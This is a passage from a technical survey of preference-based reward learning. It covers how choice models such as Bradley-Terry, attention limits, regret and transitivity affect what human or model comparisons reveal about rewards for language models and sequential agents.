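which is logistic at s = 0 and flattens in the middle as s grows. At s = 1.5, the largest value tested, the better response wins 56% of the time at a reward difference of 1 and 94% at a difference of 2. Someone who converted these figures into log-odds would conclude that the second difference is more than 11 times the first. Each run trained a small network on 1,000 comparisons among ten possible actions, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With the logistic curve all the methods did well. As s grew, DPO's reward fell, and so did that of the ranking method, which still uses a logistic loss. The profiled method earned less overall but was hardly affected by the curve. The orthogonalised method did best at every value of s.

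A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A separate reward model scored the responses, and the same family of curves turned the scores into choices. DPO again performed worse as the curve moved away from the logistic, but this time the ranking method was the most stable alternative and the other two were erratic. Because the test had only four repetitions, Kallus asks readers to treat the result as qualitative. Both tests show that assuming the wrong curve can hurt DPO, but they used invented curves and no human choices. If people's true curve is close to the logistic or the normal one, the alternatives offer much less improvement.

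The guarantees also require that the policy class contains the best policy. The problems that Gopalan and colleagues found in DPO arise when this condition fails. In that case, Kallus expects each method to produce its own best approximation, and these may differ.

### Ranking without the Bradley-Terry form

To pick the best of several responses, it is enough to rank them correctly, without learning the reward up to scale. Sun and colleagues assume only that the probability of an annotator labelling a pair correctly rises from one half towards 1 as the reward difference grows, which is true of both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. The majority then favours the better response in every pair, so with unlimited data and enough flexibility, a reward model that agrees with as many labels as possible must put the responses in the right order. Sun and colleagues call this goal order consistency.

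Their formal bound is much weaker than this argument. If a reward model agrees with a fraction 1 − δε of the labels, the bound guarantees that it orders at least 1 − 4ε − δ of pairs correctly, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are not accurate enough. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees only 70% correct ordering, and it requires the reward model to agree with 99.5% of the labels and annotators to be right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair. Real annotators make far more mistakes than that, so the bound is of little use for ordinary datasets. The majority argument tolerates noisier labels but requires unlimited data.

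Order consistency suggests a simpler way to train. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two separate examples, a response that won and a response that lost, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score. This method doesn't require a pair's score to be the difference between two rewards, and it allows models other than neural networks, such as decision trees.

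In more than 12,000 runs across six language models, the classifiers were generally better than Bradley-Terry reward models at picking the best of 500 responses. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed a logistic curve in every run, so these results don't test the choice of curve. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the two kinds of model perform with noisy, limited data.

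A classifier also needs the responses to be compared against similarly strong opponents, because it estimates how often each response wins against the opponents it was given. Suppose a response with reward 2 is mostly compared with one with reward 3, and so wins about 27% of the time, while a response with reward 1 is mostly compared with one with reward 0 and wins about 73%. The classifier would score the worse response higher. A Bradley-Terry fit takes the opponent into account and would rank the two responses correctly given a modest number of comparisons between them.

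### When the steepness varies between pairs

Everything so far has assumed that one curve serves all pairs. Suppose instead that each pair has its own steepness:

log-odds of i over j = a_ij (r_i − r_j),

with every a_ij positive and unknown. Any rewards in the right order then fit the data perfectly, because we can set a_ij to the observed log-odds divided by the reward difference. The size of the differences is lost.

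Kallus discusses a more general case, in which each pair has its own curve and we know only that it passes through one half at zero. The choices then determine only the sign of each reward difference. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the signs over enough varied pairs still determine the ratios between the weights, but learning is slower. The standard estimator for this case has an error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four times. Kallus doubts that flexible rewards such as neural networks can be recovered up to scale.

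Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a reason to expect such variation. People may choose a response only slightly more often than its rival because the two are nearly equally good, or because the difference between them is hard to notice. A fluent answer with a wrong dosage might be much worse than a clumsy correct one, but hurried annotators might prefer the correct answer only 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a reward difference of 0.2. If annotators noticed only a tenth of the difference, the true difference would be 2.

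Xing starts from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. If the cost is proportional to the information acquired, the best strategy makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the log-odds of the person's habitual choice plus the difference in payoff divided by the cost. This is the same calculation that gives the KL-penalised policy, with habit in the place of the reference model. It leads to the form

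log-odds of i over j = b_ij + a_ij (r_i − r_j),

where a_ij measures attention and b_ij is a default that has nothing to do with careful judgement, such as a liking for the response shown first. The theory yields this equation exactly only for choices in a given state of the evidence. For choice probabilities in general, Xing adopts it as an assumption.

If annotators pay equal attention to all pairs, their level of attention only rescales the reward, which does no harm. A default preference can be harmful even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. For example, if annotators favour a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, the fit adds that amount to the reward of every response in that format, and no test of fit would reveal it.

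Unequal attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and A's merits are hard to see, so attention is 0.1 when A is compared with B or C and 1 when B is compared with C. People prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 55.0%, and B to C 73.1%. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, maximum likelihood gives A a reward of 0.49, B 0.67 and C 0. B ranks above A because it wins 60% of its comparisons, while A wins 54%. Xing gives an example with the same reversal. A method that maximised agreement with the labels would get the order right here, because every majority is correct, but it would fail if a default were strong enough to reverse a majority.

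More choices of the same kind can't separate the explanations. If the attention level is free for each pair, the data determine only the order of the rewards, and if the default is free too, they don't determine even the order. Low attention also makes every comparison less informative. By Xing's bounds, telling which of two responses is better takes about a hundred times as many labels at a tenth of the attention. Changing the conditions of judgement might help. If people's preference moves from 55% to 85% when they get more time or a fact-checking tool, the original result reflected a hidden difference.

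Xing also reports measurements from a visual comparison task, where the steepness of people's choice curves varied sixfold between evaluators and the direction of their gaze acted like a default. These results support the model's assumptions, but they don't show how much attention varies between pairs of texts, which is what matters for reward models.

### A separate spread for each response

Another way to let the steepness vary is to attach the noise to the responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean reward r and a spread s, so that people's impressions of it follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Then

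P(i preferred to j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²)).

They do this because annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better. A Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split only as a small reward difference, but in their model it may also reflect widely varying impressions of one response.

Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every choice probability unchanged. This alone would be harmless, since it only amounts to choosing a zero and a unit. But with few responses, the choice probabilities may not determine the means and variances even after we fix the zero and the unit. Suppose A, B and C have means 2, 1 and 0 and a variance of 1 each. People then prefer A to B and B to C 76% of the time, and A to C 92%. Variances of 1, 2.61 and 4 give the same three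 percentages if the gap between the means is 1.34 for A and B and 1.82 for B and C, so the second gap is now about a third larger than the first instead of equal to it. Three responses have four free parameters after we fix the zero and the unit, but only three pairs. Five responses have eight parameters and ten pairs, but few preference datasets compare five responses to one prompt in every combination.

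The proposed remedy is to rate individual responses against two fixed thresholds, τ_1 < τ_2, which amounts to sorting them into bad, normal and good. Let q_1 and q_2 be the probabilities that a response exceeds each threshold, and let z_1 = Φ⁻¹(q_1) and z_2 = Φ⁻¹(q_2). Since z_k = (r − τ_k)/s, two equations give the two unknowns:

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and r = τ_1 + s z_1.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has mean 1 and spread 1. If it exceeds the lower threshold only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

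The ratings alone achieve this identification. They also remove the free constant for each prompt, provided that the thresholds mean the same thing for all prompts. Adding the comparisons through a joint loss improves precision. But this approach again requires an assumption about the curve, because two probabilities determine a mean and a spread only if we already know the shape of the distribution.

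Existing datasets rarely contain such ratings, so Fang and colleagues created them by applying thresholds, set at chosen quantiles, to scores from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. They report that both the reward models and the trained policies improved on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. However, the proof requires the rating and the comparison to reflect the same human impression. A threshold on another model's score gives no direct information about how much people's impressions vary, so the improvement may come partly from the extra scores themselves.

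### Preference strength and response times

If choice frequencies are an unreliable guide to the size of a reward difference, other evidence could replace them, even if it only ranks the differences by size. Kaufmann and colleagues note a 1955 result that, under suitable conditions, knowing which of any two reward differences is larger determines the reward up to scale and a constant. Choice frequencies give this ranking if the same curve relates reward difference to choice probability for every pair, even if the curve is unknown. If its steepness varies between pairs, response times or stated strength of preference could still give the ranking.

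Their method, ResponseRank, groups the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group. For response times a group might contain one annotator's comparisons, since some people are always slow. The method sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest and discards the actual times. If d_1, …, d_k are the reward model's differences between preferred and rejected responses, in that order, training maximises the product over j of

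e^(d_j) / (e^(d_j) + e^(d_(j+1)) + … + e^(d_k) + 1).

The final 1 represents an imaginary comparison that has no reward difference and should rank below every real comparison. When the group has only one comparison, the expression is σ(d_1), so the usual Bradley-Terry loss is a special case.

If the first of two comparisons was answered faster and the reward model assigns them reward differences of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.72. If it assigns 1 and 2, the loss is 1.53. The ordinary loss would be 0.44 in both cases. The method doesn't assume how many seconds correspond to a unit of reward, but it assumes a form for the noise. Under this formula, the probability that the signal correctly orders two comparisons is σ(d_1 − d_2), so the signal must reflect differences in strength about as noisily as choices reflect differences in reward.

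ResponseRank needed less data than the Bradley-Terry fit in simulations that gave each group its own random response speed. A rival method that predicted response times from a fixed formula did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry fit because it ignored these speeds. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, ResponseRank lost its advantage, so the gain came from the timing.

Results with people were mixed. MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between language-model responses, has four annotators per comparison and records their response times and whether each preference was slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with each of these signals and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry fit and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match that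 fit's final score. Using stated strength raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly, possibly because they included the time annotators spent rating strength and writing justifications.

The gain from agreement requires several annotators for each pair, and the Bradley-Terry fit in this test ignored how their votes split. Some of the benefit on MultiPref's own test data may also be unrelated to strength, since even random rankings beat the standard fit there, apparently by reducing overfitting. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2. In simulated control tasks, where the true difference in reward served as the signal, policies generally improved, but often by less than the uncertainty in the results.

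Each signal depends on a different assumption about people. Stated strength is reliable only if an annotator uses "slight" and "clear" consistently from one pair to the next. Agreement is reliable only if people split because the responses are close, and it fails if they have different tastes or if most of them overlook the same flaw. Response times are reliable only if faster answers mean larger differences, at least for the same person on similar tasks. An annotator who misses a wrong dosage may answer quickly and call the preference clear, so the mistaken choice would be ranked among the strongest by both response time and stated strength.

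## Comparing sequences of actions and identifying the reward of each step

So far each option has had a single reward. When people compare clips of a simulated robot, each option is a sequence of steps, and developers want a reward for every step to train the robot. They have to infer from the comparisons how the reward of a sequence divides among its steps.

At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and earns a step reward r(s, a, s′). A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A segment is a run of n consecutive steps, and its partial return is the sum of its step rewards,

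G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1),

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 it is a plain sum. The standard assumption, which Christiano and colleagues also made, is that people compare segments by partial return:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the partial return in place of the reward. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the difference in partial return between any two segments linked by a chain of comparisons. Whether they also determine the reward of each step depends on which segments people compare.

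### Potential shaping

Some changes to the step rewards barely affect the totals. Choose a number Φ(s) for every state, with zero for states in which the task has ended, and replace the step rewards by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. When we add up the steps of a segment, the new terms cancel in pairs and leave only γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). In a complete run, γ^n Φ(s_n) also disappears, because the task has ended or the discount has shrunk it to zero. The return therefore falls by Φ(s_0), whatever the agent does.

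For example, suppose a courier can go from the depot to a customer through a shop, with step rewards of −1 and 10, or through a park, with step rewards of −2 and 10. Without discounting, the returns are 9 and 8. If the potential is 5 at the shop and zero elsewhere, the step rewards through the shop become 4 and 5. The returns are still 9 and 8, but the reward for going to the shop is now positive instead of negative.

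Skalse and colleagues build on a 1999 result that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Shaping lowers the return of every continuation from a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order stays the same.

### What comparisons of segments determine

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a known discount factor, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model with known steepness. Under these assumptions, comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They leave undetermined only the rewards of impossible transitions, such as walking through a wall.

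Comparisons can identify the reward of each step because the segments can have any length, including one step or none. An empty segment has a partial return of zero, so if people prefer a single step to it 73.1% of the time, the reward of that step is 1. It's hard to know how a person would judge an empty clip, but people can instead compare a two-step segment with its own first step. The partial returns are then r_0 + γr_1 and r_0, so the log-odds equal γr_1 and give the reward of the second step. Comparing single steps with each other then gives the remaining rewards.

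Complete runs from a starting state leave more freedom. Transitions that no run can reach may have any reward, and the rewards may also differ by potential shaping, provided that Φ has the same value at every starting state. (Otherwise the returns of runs from different starting states would change by different amounts, and comparisons between them would show it.)

To see why no other freedom remains, suppose two rewards give the same choice probabilities for all complete runs. Their returns must differ by the same constant on every run. Take several runs that share an opening up to some state s and then diverge. The shared opening contributes the same amount to the difference in each run, so the difference from s onwards must also be the same, however the run continues. It depends only on s, so we can call it Φ(s). The difference on a single step from s to s′ is therefore Φ(s) minus the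 discounted Φ(s′), which has the form of potential shaping.

This remaining ambiguity in the reward doesn't affect which policy is best in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that this also holds when training includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives every action equal probability.

### Choices without noise

As with single options, noiseless choices between segments reveal only the order of their partial returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of all possible segments can never reveal whether every reward has been multiplied by a positive number. They also prove that any undetectable change to the rewards of possible transitions must preserve the order of those rewards and keep zero rewards at zero. Whether other changes that meet these conditions are detectable depends on the environment.

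In some environments it is enough to change the best policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. The agent should take the risk if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. As with the earlier coin flip, the order of the outcomes doesn't determine which action is better. Bradley-Terry noise would barely distinguish the two cases, since people would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9.

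The same problem can arise in a deterministic environment if all segments have a fixed length. Suppose an agent can finish a task with one step that has a reward of −2 or by a detour of two steps. People who compare single steps prefer each step of the detour to the direct step whether the detour's steps have rewards of −0.5 each or −1.5 each. But the detour's total reward is −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so the detour is better than the direct step only in the first case.

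Skalse and colleagues show that at least three changes to the reward have no effect on noiseless comparisons of complete runs: potential shaping, rescaling, and changes to the reward of unreachable transitions. There may be others. If people instead compare gambles between runs and choose the one with the higher average return, only these three changes have no effect on their choices, even without noise.

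### Using the reward in a different environment

Developers often train a robot in simulation and then use it in the real world, where actions may have different effects. Potential shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged there, as long as the discount is the same and the task ends in the same states. Transitions that were impossible or unreachable during training are a bigger problem. If a door was locked in every clip that people compared, no comparison constrains the reward for going through it. Once the door is open, the robot's behaviour depends on whatever reward the network assigns to going through.

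Rewards learned from some other kinds of data transfer even less well. From an expert's demonstrations, we can learn at most the average reward of an action over the states that might follow it. If winning and losing are equally likely, rewards of 11 for winning and −10 for losing have the same average as rewards of 1 and 0. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the averages become 8.9 and 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for any data that we could calculate from the expected return of each action in each state. Whatever averages we choose for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward produces them and still fits the original data perfectly.

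This theorem does not apply to comparisons by partial return, because people see which state actually followed. It also requires rewards that depend on the next state, since a reward that depends only on the current state and action does not need to be averaged over possible next states.

### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose an agent earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal three steps away, with no discounting. Its best return is −3. If we add 2 to every step reward, the agent earns 1 per step. Going straight to the goal then earns 3 and wandering for 100 steps earns 100, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

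Comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal this change. If both segments have four steps, both partial returns rise by 8 and their difference stays the same. Knox and colleagues point out that the problem affects any task in which runs can have different lengths, and that noise in the choices doesn't help solve it. In their grid-world tests, learning by partial return failed catastrophically unless they corrected for this problem.

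This is consistent with the theorem that comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step, because that theorem relies on segments of different lengths. If each step has a reward of −1, a two-step segment has a partial return of −2 and a five-step segment has −5, so people prefer the shorter one 95.3% of the time. If the reward were 1 per step, they would prefer the longer one equally often. A few such comparisons would distinguish between the two rewards, but developers normally show people clips of the same length.

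If a task never ends and γ is below 1, adding a constant c to the reward of every step is the same as potential shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it is harmless. The equivalence does not hold in tasks that end, including this one, because the potential must be zero at the end. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why developers often force every run to last the same number of steps, which makes all policies gain the same amount from the constant.

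Comparisons of single-step segments also can't identify the discount factor γ, which Skalse and colleagues take as given. If an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, it should wait only if γ is above 0.5. But people would compare the two steps the same way whatever the value of γ.

### The regret model

People may judge a segment by something other than the rewards within it. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is four steps away. One segment moves two steps towards the goal, and another moves two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard assumption implies that people choose between them at random, but most people would surely prefer the segment that moves towards the goal.

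Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segments by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus V(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, and

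P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

If actions have certain effects and there is no discounting, the formula for regret simplifies to

regret = V(s_0) − (G + V(s_n)).

In the example, V is −4 at the start. The first segment ends where V is −2, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends where V is −6, so its regret is 4, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98.2% of the time. The two models agree when actions have deterministic effects and both segments begin in the same state and run until the task ends, but they can disagree about segments that stop earlier.

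The regret model also solves the constant-shift problem. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length determine the set of best policies, even if the discount is unknown. A learned reward that reproduces every choice probability must rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward. Regret can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only for segments made up entirely of best actions, so the segments with the lowest regret are optimal under both rewards. Together, these segments contain every best action in every state, so the two rewards have the same best policies. The proof assumes only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and choose each equally often when the regrets are equal, so it doesn't need the logistic curve or any noise.

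This is a weaker kind of identification than identifying the step rewards themselves, which is a disadvantage when the environment changes. We can calculate regret from the expected return of each action, so the negative theorem about transfer applies to regret comparisons. If people ignore luck when they judge a segment, their comparisons don't reveal how good each outcome was.

The model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is harder in a field they don't know well. When outcomes depend on chance, it assumes they prefer a good decision that turned out badly to a bad decision that turned out well. Knox and colleagues think people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

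### Evidence from a delivery game

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some squares held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. The subjects learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving before each comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the experimenters removed those who had misunderstood the task, 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences remained.

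Because the true rewards were known, the experimenters could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and test how well each predicted people's choices. They fitted only the scale of the reward and tested on held-out data. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing, but both models predicted individual choices poorly. In pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

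With roughly 20 to 90 preferences in the training set, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned with the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always reached near-optimal driving. The training data favored the partial return model, since the experimenters had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than random driving.

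The results give good reason to doubt that people judge short clips by partial return. But they come from a single simple game, and the subjects had just learned its goal and how to reach it. Someone judging an unfamiliar robot or a long piece of code may find it much harder to tell how far each action falls short of the best one.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, many developers have trained agents on the wrong quantity. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The usual method fits a function whose sum over each segment explains people's choices. When those choices follow regret, that function is the advantage, but developers then use it as a reward.

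Using the learned advantage as a reward does no harm if the fit is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and worse actions have negative advantages, so a policy earns the maximum total of zero only by always taking best actions. The advantage is also the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V, averaged over the possible next states. Using it makes training easier, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward.

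When the fit is imperfect, the unknown constant again causes problems. In the example with −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2, so going back and forth once earns −2. If the learned function is too high by 1.5 everywhere, the same loop earns 1, and an agent trained on it will go back and forth forever. Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent would avoid ending the task if any loop had a positive total, and would end it if every loop had a negative total. They ran 1,080 simulations with choices generated by regret, comparing agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest value. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction was right about which did better in 73 of them.

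Taking the action with the highest learned value avoids the problem, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. But this method is right only if people judge by regret. Letting segments continue past the end of the task, with extra steps that earn zero, is a remedy that doesn't depend on that assumption. A segment that finishes early then has fewer steps that the constant could affect, so even comparisons between segments of equal length provide evidence about the constant. In simulations, this brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

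### Language models and the reward of each token

Developers of language models usually treat a whole response as one action, even in a conversation with many turns, and train the model to maximise the score of each response separately. Knox and colleagues note that this is odd if the score is a reward, because it ignores how a response affects the rest of the conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes later effects, and the training procedure would be the same. But this interpretation requires annotators to consider where the conversation is heading, and the delivery game provides no evidence that they do.

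A response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Comparisons of whole responses to a prompt can determine the sum of each response's token rewards, up to a constant for that prompt, but not how the sum divides among the tokens. Suppose two responses of two tokens each share their first token and have total rewards of 2 and 0. The first token's reward could be 0 and the second tokens' rewards 2 and 0, or the first token's reward could be 5 and the second tokens' rewards −3 and −5. The two divisions differ by potential shaping, with a potential for each unfinished text.

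This ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy, which depends only on the totals, but it may affect how quickly training finds that policy. Knox and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the last token earns the score of the whole response and every other token earns zero. DPO instead divides the reward among the tokens, because the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. That division follows from the requirement that next-token probabilities sum to one, and the comparisons would fit any other division equally well. So if a developer uses token rewards to find where an answer goes wrong, the result reflects a convention or the network's generalisation, and comparisons of whole responses can't confirm it.

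### Influencing how people judge

Developers could try to change how people judge instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game and variants of it. They left the game's rewards unchanged and tried to influence how people used them to compare segments.

In the first experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, which requires already knowing the true reward. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, and in a follow-up they asked for preferences in a different game. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first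 experiment had about 40 subjects per group, and the other experiments had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Target model | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
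| Training, different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on the experimenters' reading of performance curves, without a statistical test. With so few subjects, it is weaker evidence than the column before it. The improvement after regret training in a different game is especially hard to interpret, because the trained subjects' choices fit regret no better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. They also note that the control group already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

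A further test added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on people's choices. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge a segment by its rewards and end position, including any luck. Instead, it significantly shifted their choices towards regret, which ignores luck. The wording of the question evidently affects people's choices, but in ways that are hard to predict.

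Training people to judge by partial return in the same game made their choices fit the partial-return model better, but the reward learned from those choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to the identification problems of partial return. A constant that cancels in every comparison can't be recovered from people's choices, even if they follow the model perfectly.

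They also suggest collecting separate datasets for different preference models. Someone who judges outcomes would prefer a winning lottery ticket to a losing one, while someone who judges decisions would consider both purchases a mistake. Comparisons of single steps by partial return determine the step rewards up to a constant, and adding regret comparisons would rule out any constant that changes the best policy.

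## Preferences that no single reward can reproduce

Partial return and regret both give each segment a single number, but people's actual choice probabilities may not fit any set of numbers. The Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters for the n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities among n options, so it imposes

n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2

independent restrictions. That is one restriction for three options, six for five and 4,851 for a hundred.

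### The cycle condition

Write ℓ_ij for the log-odds of preferring i to j, so that ℓ_ji = −ℓ_ij. Under the Bradley-Terry model ℓ_ij = r_i − r_j, and the rewards cancel around any cycle of comparisons:

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle in the comparison graph, some set of rewards reproduces every choice probability. We can find these rewards by adding log-odds along paths, as before. Two paths to the same option form a cycle, so they give the same reward. If people compare every pair, checking the triangles is enough, because any longer cycle splits into triangles.

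Taking exponentials turns the condition for three options into

p_AB p_BC p_CA = p_BA p_CB p_AC.

If someone makes the three choices independently, the left side is the probability that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. The Bradley-Terry model therefore allows cycles in individual choices, as long as both directions are equally likely, so a few observed cycles are not evidence against it. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each direction has a probability of 6.4%, and about one set of three choices in eight is cyclic. With equal rewards, one set in four is cyclic.

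If the comparison graph has no cycles, any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition. A typical reward-modelling dataset has no cycles, so it can't be used to test the condition, however many pairs it contains. Testing requires repeated comparisons of the same few responses. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 60% of the time each, a test at the 5% level needs about 200 comparisons in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the violation.

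### Transitivity is a weaker requirement

A set of preferences can violate the cycle condition without being cyclic. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model requires odds of exactly 6 to 1 for A over C. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) compares the model with three weaker conditions, which only set a minimum for how often people prefer A to C.

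| Condition | How often people must prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | Exactly 85.7% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80%, the larger of the two percentages |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60%, the smaller of the two |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |

Fang and colleagues note in their survey that strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever one increasing curve turns reward differences into choice probabilities for all pairs. If people preferred A to C only 70% of the time, no such curve could explain their choices, whether logistic, normal or any other. In the earlier example of uneven attention, people preferred A to B 52.5% of the time, B to C 73.1% and A to C 55.0%. These preferences violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate and weak ones. A reward can still rank the three options in agreement with every majority,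 but it can't reproduce the percentages. Every possible ranking contradicts some majority only when weak transitivity fails.

### How often people and models violate these conditions

There is little direct evidence on whether people's preferences between language-model responses are cyclic. Papers that propose alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model tend to cite old psychology experiments. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites one from 1954, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites another from 1969. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of people's ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt the ratings, but random error could produce it even if the underlying preferences contain no cycles.

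Language models used as judges are easier to test, because researchers can have them compare every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare, pair by pair, three models' responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following. They presented each pair twice in each order and averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to its two possible answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were cyclic on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whichever models it judged, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo can't tell the responses apart and falls back on biases such as favoring the response in a certain position.

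These cycles are better evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than cycles in single choices, because they appear in the judge's averaged probabilities. But most of them disappear when the comparison is between whole models rather than on single prompts. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts and found no cycles among 20 models. A few appeared when they showed each pair in only one order, chosen at random.

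Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested language models as judges of long answers to factual questions. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They treat a set of three answers as untestable when one answer wins its first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't then complete a cycle. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but they measured cycles only in the models' judgements.

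*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested weak transitivity in language models' choices between moral principles, using 12 sets of short scenarios. No model's choices were weakly transitive on all 12, but most sets of choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The choices rarely looked like random draws from several rankings.

A dataset that passes such a test may still contain violations of transitivity. The usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset passes easily. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that positive evidence for transitivity requires a test that assumes a violation and rejects that assumption only if the data are clear enough.

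### When a reward can reproduce the data

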